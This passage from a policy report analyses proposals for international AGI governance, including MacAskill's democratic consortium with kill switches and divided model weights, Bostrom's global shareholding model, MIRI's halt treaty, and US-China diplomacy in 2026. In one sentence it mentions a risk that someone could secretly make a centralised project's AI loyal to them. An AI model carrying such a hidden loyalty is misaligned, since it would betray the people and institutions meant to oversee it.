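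This would protect a stored model well, but a running model is harder to protect because the chips need usable weights. Half of the chips would be on American soil. A government that took over a data centre while the model was running might get a working copy without anyone's permission, unless the hardware itself prevented access to the weights.

The kill switches are meant to deter this, but MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept them. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The allies could then weaken an American breakaway project but not stop it. MacAskill also doesn't say whether one founder could shut down every data centre by itself. That would let a single hacked or panicking government halt the whole project, but if several had to act together, the United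 States might move before they agreed.

### The alternatives, and what the US would gain

MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by the United States alone mainly because he fears that AGI could turn one government into a dictatorship. The other members would worry about losing power, so they would demand checks and balances. He also thinks that the typical leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to want authoritarian rule than a leader picked at random. The members might gain a longer lead and more time to pause by pooling their resources, but secrets might be harder to keep with more countries involved.

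A project led by the UN would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but the United States would have to give up a great deal of power, and the Security Council might deadlock. MacAskill and Hadshar also fear it would be more prone to authoritarianism. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents considered rule by the military or a strong leader a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, only 31% agreed.

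They add that moving from one ruler to a government representing 100 million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only one more. This might be a reasonable way to think about moral diversity, since the first few million people probably add more new viewpoints than the last few million, but it is a poor way to think about fairness because it makes leaving out most of humanity look negligible. MacAskill acknowledges that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

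Forethought's researchers disagree about whether a monopoly would be better than regulated private development. MacAskill wants a monopoly because companies would have more time to deal with safety if they weren't competing, and because governments could improve security. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. No rival company would have the skill and motive to expose misconduct, such as someone secretly making the AI loyal to them. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models to everyone else, and it might ignore any internal checks once it was powerful enough. China might respond by centralising its own AI development and trying harder to steal the model weights, so the Western lead might not grow.

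Divided weights and foreign kill switches partly answer this, because they are harder to ignore than an oversight board, but they don't replace scrutiny from competitors. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he wrote the draft. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both possibilities weaken the case for a monopoly.

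Even a desirable plan would need American support. MacAskill argues that the United States would benefit by sharing the costs, securing its supply of chips, and more easily recruiting foreign researchers who don't want to help one country dominate the world. Allies could also apply pressure by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China, to close their markets to American AI, or to start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that competes with Boeing. He thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan would require so little of the United States.

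If the United States gives up almost nothing, the plan is easier to win support for in Washington but less useful to the allies, who would be paying for a project they barely control. The kill switches and the two-thirds rule for founders would make it a real partnership, but an American negotiator would probably try to remove them first.

### Selling shares to the world instead

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model that needs no new international organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or impose confiscatory taxes. Some shares could carry many more votes than others.

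This is fairly close to how AI companies already work, so it could start almost immediately and wouldn't need huge amounts of public money. Foreign governments and wealthy individuals would have a stake in the leading project, which might make them less inclined to sabotage it. American investors would have a reason to resist a government takeover. Bostrom also argues that shareholding would spread ownership more widely than a national project. He puts the Gini coefficient for global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. For an American project, it would be about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none.

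One reader objected that the plan would hand a huge windfall to founders and early investors who, in the reader's view, had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that he favoured a presumption against confiscating investments made under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax enormous gains at higher rates. He told another reader about a "dual veto", in which both the company and its host government would have to approve a decision, whereas a nationalised project would need only the government's approval.

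Bostrom's plan is easier to start than MacAskill's, but it helps less with the race. Commercial competition would continue unless the government suppressed all but one company, which would bring back the worry about concentrated power. Bostrom concedes that the chance to buy shares is not enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own AGI projects. Foreign shareholders would also need protection in case the United States broke its word and seized the company. He suggests spreading data centres across several countries and installing remote kill switches, set so that no single foreign government could shut the company down. His plan would then need the same safeguard that MacAskill doubts the United States would accept.

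## What China and other outsiders would get, and what would be withheld

The nine founders of MacAskill's consortium have less than a tenth of the world's people. Every other country would deal with it from outside unless it bought its way in. Under the draft treaty that Forethought published, a non-member in good standing would receive:

- a fraction of the consortium's profits
- paid access to the models that the consortium chooses to offer, through an API (an online connection that lets customers use a model without holding a copy)
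- the ability to trade in new products that AI develops
- a non-coercion commitment
- a "fair share" of newly valuable resources

To qualify, a country must not have tried to train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the consortium's permission, and this must be verifiable. It must also not have launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. A country that fails either test loses all five benefits, and members exclude it from AI-related trade. MacAskill hopes that countries outside the consortium would also stop supplying that country with chips, and he names China and Russia as possible targets.

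The non-coercion commitment is a promise not to use AI "to violate any country's national sovereignty, or to persecute people on its own soil". The second half is ambiguous, but presumably stops members from using AI to persecute their own citizens. The first half covers "any country", but the commitment is listed among the benefits that only countries in good standing receive. Taken literally, this means that a country that trains a forbidden model also loses the promise that nobody will use AI against it, even though it is the country most likely to be frightened. It would be safer to make the promise unconditional and let only the money and trade depend on good behaviour.

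The draft invites China by name to join as an ordinary member. China isn't a founder because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make Chinese membership more likely. As a member, China would get votes and could buy frontier chips. In return, it would need approval for its largest training runs, and inspectors would check that it wasn't building AI that could meaningfully automate AI research. But even an applicant willing to pay and obey the rules could be turned away by a two-thirds vote.

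### What China's share would be worth

If all 193 members of the United Nations qualify, China would get about 0.9% of the total equity from the 10% reserved for countries in good standing. This estimate is the report's own, not MacAskill's. Half of the 10% is shared equally, which gives each country about 0.026%. The other half is divided by population, and China would get about 0.85% from it because it has about 1.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people. Leaving out the nine founders raises China's total to nearly 1%.

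China's share would be 0.9% of the profits of one organisation, the consortium, which is far less than the 20% of all power and resources in MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2025 argument for a deal between rivals. If the consortium made $10 trillion a year, China would receive $90 billion, roughly 0.5% of its current GDP. China would probably gain more from cheap AI services, and might gain more from the newly valuable resources, but the draft doesn't specify what share of those resources would be fair.

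Suppose, generously, that the whole package amounts to 0.9% of everything. With the logarithmic values used earlier, China would find this as good as a one-in-three chance of winning the race outright. It should therefore refuse if it thinks its chance of winning is 40%. If it thinks its chance is 20%, it should accept only if it believes the consortium is at least 60% likely to keep its word. If the promise were a fifth of everything, 26% would be enough. And if China values shares in proportion to their size, or cares mainly about relative power, 0.9% is far too little.

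China could also buy some of the 23% of equity for sale. A 10% stake would probably give it more votes than any founder except the United States, so the founders would likely object.

### Access without the weights

MacAskill wants outsiders to benefit from AGI without being able to copy it. The consortium would keep the model weights, so it could refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who broke the rules. Under the draft treaty, the models must be secure enough that nobody can steal them, even with a state-level cyberattack, or realistically alter them into unsafe ones. Only members could buy frontier chips, defined as Nvidia's H100 or better.

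These limits would slow proliferation but also make outsiders dependent on the consortium. A country that accepted them would give up frontier training, lose access to the chips it would need to resume it, and rely on a service that the consortium could switch off. Over time, it would become less able to respond if the consortium broke the deal.

The limit on training is looser than it looks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. A country could use roughly 250 times that much computing power and still be in good standing. They add that better algorithms and data make models more capable for the same amount of computing power. MacAskill lets the consortium change the threshold to allow for this. However, he doesn't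 list such changes among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently lower the threshold alone, and outsiders would have no vote on a rule that determined their standing.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests giving an international project a monopoly only on large training runs that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes, whereas a limit based only on computing power would also restrict useful AI. Governments would encourage AI for forecasting, policy advice, education and negotiation through grants, prizes and promises to buy the results.

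Sharing advanced capabilities would give outsiders less reason to race, because they would have many of these capabilities without building their own AI industry. As they became richer and better advised, they would also have more to lose from a confrontation. The United States might even benefit from a rival having some of these systems. For example, an AI that is good at finding treaties that benefit both sides is more useful if both sides have it.

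Forbidden models would be hard to tell from permitted ones. A model that writes excellent software can probably help with AI research, and one reader of the proposal asked how anyone would draw the line. Forethought replies, in effect, that the law bans financial fraud without specifying every form of it. Inspectors could audit a model several times during training, supervisors could work inside the companies, and executives who broke the rules could go to jail. This might work for a few companies whose governments wanted to enforce the rules. It would not work for a Chinese government project, because the government would not jail people for carrying out its own project. As algorithms improve, dangerous training runs may also become cheap enough for more than a few developers. Forethought admits that someone might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things, which is another reason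 to sell access to models without handing over their weights.

### Holding a rival back while promising to share

MacAskill's 2025 essay *How to make the future better* recommends both restraining China and reassuring it. To stop autocracies from dominating the world after AGI, he suggests targeted export controls on chips, strong security against model theft, and opposition to building huge American data centres in autocratic countries. He also suggests treaties between the United States and China, and credible promises to share benefits and respect sovereignty. He acknowledges that many of the actions he lists carry risks, including feeding an arms race.

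Export controls and security could give the United States a large enough lead to slow down safely, and they don't require China's consent. An agreement with China could also preserve that lead. China might let the United States go through the intelligence explosion alone if it were guaranteed a fairly good outcome, because otherwise the United States might win and end Communist Party rule. The two countries could check compliance by tracking computing power or AI researchers. MacAskill thinks leaders on both sides would also dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because it would threaten their positions.

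MacAskill is reluctant to give authoritarian states formal power over the project. This fits with his expectation that democracies would be better at moral reflection, compromise and trade. All three would matter a great deal if the project became a world government.

If China weighed only the odds and payoffs, export controls would make it more willing to accept a small offer. If they reduced its chance of winning from 20% to 5%, the smallest share it would accept under the logarithmic values would fall from about 0.3% to 0.04%. But China would have less reason to trust a promise of future generosity from the country holding it back. Export controls and benefit sharing are more compatible if China can get the controls lifted by cooperating. MacAskill's draft partly provides for this by letting members buy frontier chips.

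### What the Global South gains, and can't decide

Most poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, often called the Global South, would give up very little to be in good standing, because they would be promising not to do training runs that they couldn't afford anyway. Calculated as for China, India would get about 0.9% of the equity and Nigeria about 0.17%. The half that is split equally between countries favours tiny states, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get nearly a sixth as much as Nigeria.

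The dividend per person would be small unless profits were enormous. If the consortium made $10 trillion a year, the entire reserved 10% would be about $130 a year for each person outside the founding countries. The United States would own roughly 110 times as much equity per person, although it would have to pay for its stake, while outside countries would get theirs free. Access to AI doctors, teachers and engineers might matter far more to a poor country than the dividend, but the consortium would decide which models to sell.

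Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. None of the reserved shares is large enough to qualify, even if a free share counts as an investment. Outsiders therefore wouldn't help decide what the AI's constitution allowed, who was in good standing or what counted as a fair share of new resources.

MacAskill and Hadshar defend this in Forethought's note on world government. They think pushing for global democracy might lead the United States to build AGI alone. They also object to the obvious voting rules. With one vote per country, each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could take control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

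These are reasonable objections to those two rules, but they don't show that outsiders should have no votes. For instance, non-members could jointly elect a few board members who could veto changes to the good-standing rules and the division of new resources. The United States could still run almost everything else.

The Global South also has little bargaining power. MacAskill wants non-members to benefit, especially those that might steal model weights or cut corners on safety, and mentions fairness only in brackets. A country that can't do either has little recourse if its benefits are late or small.

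### The offer in late 2026

Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the Chinese government sees a gap this small, it may well put its chance of winning closer to 40% than 20%, and at 40% even the generous reading of China's 0.9% is too little.

Selling access to a model also carries a security risk. Customers can copy some of the model's abilities without its weights by training a weaker model on its outputs, which is called distillation. To prevent this, the consortium would have to restrict or closely monitor the access it was offering as a benefit.

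Outsiders have their own reason for doubt, because they can lose access quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the American government ordered it to restrict foreign access to that model and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from the public altogether. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but was still limiting Mythos 5 to approved American users in July. An outsider that had given up its own frontier models would be much more exposed to a decision like this.

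China already offers outsiders an alternative to the consortium's models. Almost all Chinese models are open source, and MacCarthy and Schonander explain that China chose this approach to embed them widely in infrastructure at home and abroad. A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Washington decides, so outsiders would want to pay for the consortium's models only if they were much better.

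Diplomacy has moved forward, but on much smaller questions. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI after their Beijing summit in May 2026. At a second summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the meeting. According to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026), by 17 November the governments had announced no separate date for the dialogue and hadn't said publicly which incidents would require an alert. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but it uses the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", so the name is little evidence that either leader expects an intelligence explosion.

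### What the two governments could negotiate

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, doubts that binding, enforceable agreements are possible now. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", where each country reduces risks for its own reasons and shares some of what it learns. Sheehan would give a rival a technique that made its models 25% safer and only 2% more capable. But he would reject a Chinese offer of safety measures in exchange for looser chip controls, because he thinks a government that doesn't care about the problem won't do the work properly.

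MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, another think tank, agree. They want technical experts to meet regularly, and would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Their example is the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government already thought this was sensible, so neither relied on the other's promise.

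MacAskill's offer is the kind of exchange they rule out, since a country gives up frontier training in return for money, access and security. Political distrust is a bigger obstacle to the offer than Sheehan's objection, which applies less strongly here. Testing a model for subtle dangers requires real effort, but a country can obey a cap on training reluctantly, as long as others can verify that it does.

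*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the United States keep its technology out of China's AI development while opening diplomatic channels that cover AGI. It also recommends an exercise to test when and how America might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China develops it first. These recommendations support MacAskill's view that a losing country might turn to theft or attack, though here that country is the United States. The paper is more sceptical that winning would bring dominance, because the winner would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power. It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. If that's right, China may be less frightened of losing, but also less interested in making concessions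 to avoid it.

### Stopping instead of sharing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, wants a treaty to halt its development. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition, led jointly by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold, and monitor those above 10^22. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities. The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms, since otherwise AI could keep improving on the permitted hardware.

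China would be in a much better position under this treaty than in MacAskill's consortium. It would be one of the two initial members of the executive council, and it wouldn't have to trust the United States to win the AI race, because nobody would be allowed to win it. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead, that everyone would forgo some benefits of AI, and that inspections might leak secrets. They also say the political will for the treaty doesn't yet exist. The Global South would still have little influence at first. Its countries would be offered access to AI for permitted uses if they joined, and could face economic sanctions if they refused.

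### Who gets the resources in space

Whether countries receive a promised share of newly valuable resources may depend on who can reach them. In a November 2026 podcast summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Tom Davidson and former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack discussed how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They considered whether America could lock rivals out of space, and whether a lead there could make up for China pulling ahead in industry on Earth. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites or attacking launch sites. They also discussed whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but not use it.

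This could affect a bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens. American negotiators would have more leverage, and China would have more reason to want a specific promise about space, which "fair share" is too vague to provide. MacAskill has suggested restrictions on taking resources in space that would start only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Most governments think rapid expansion into space is at least decades away, so they might agree to such a rule now, expecting to give up little. For China, an enforceable version could be worth far more than 0.9% of the consortium's profits.
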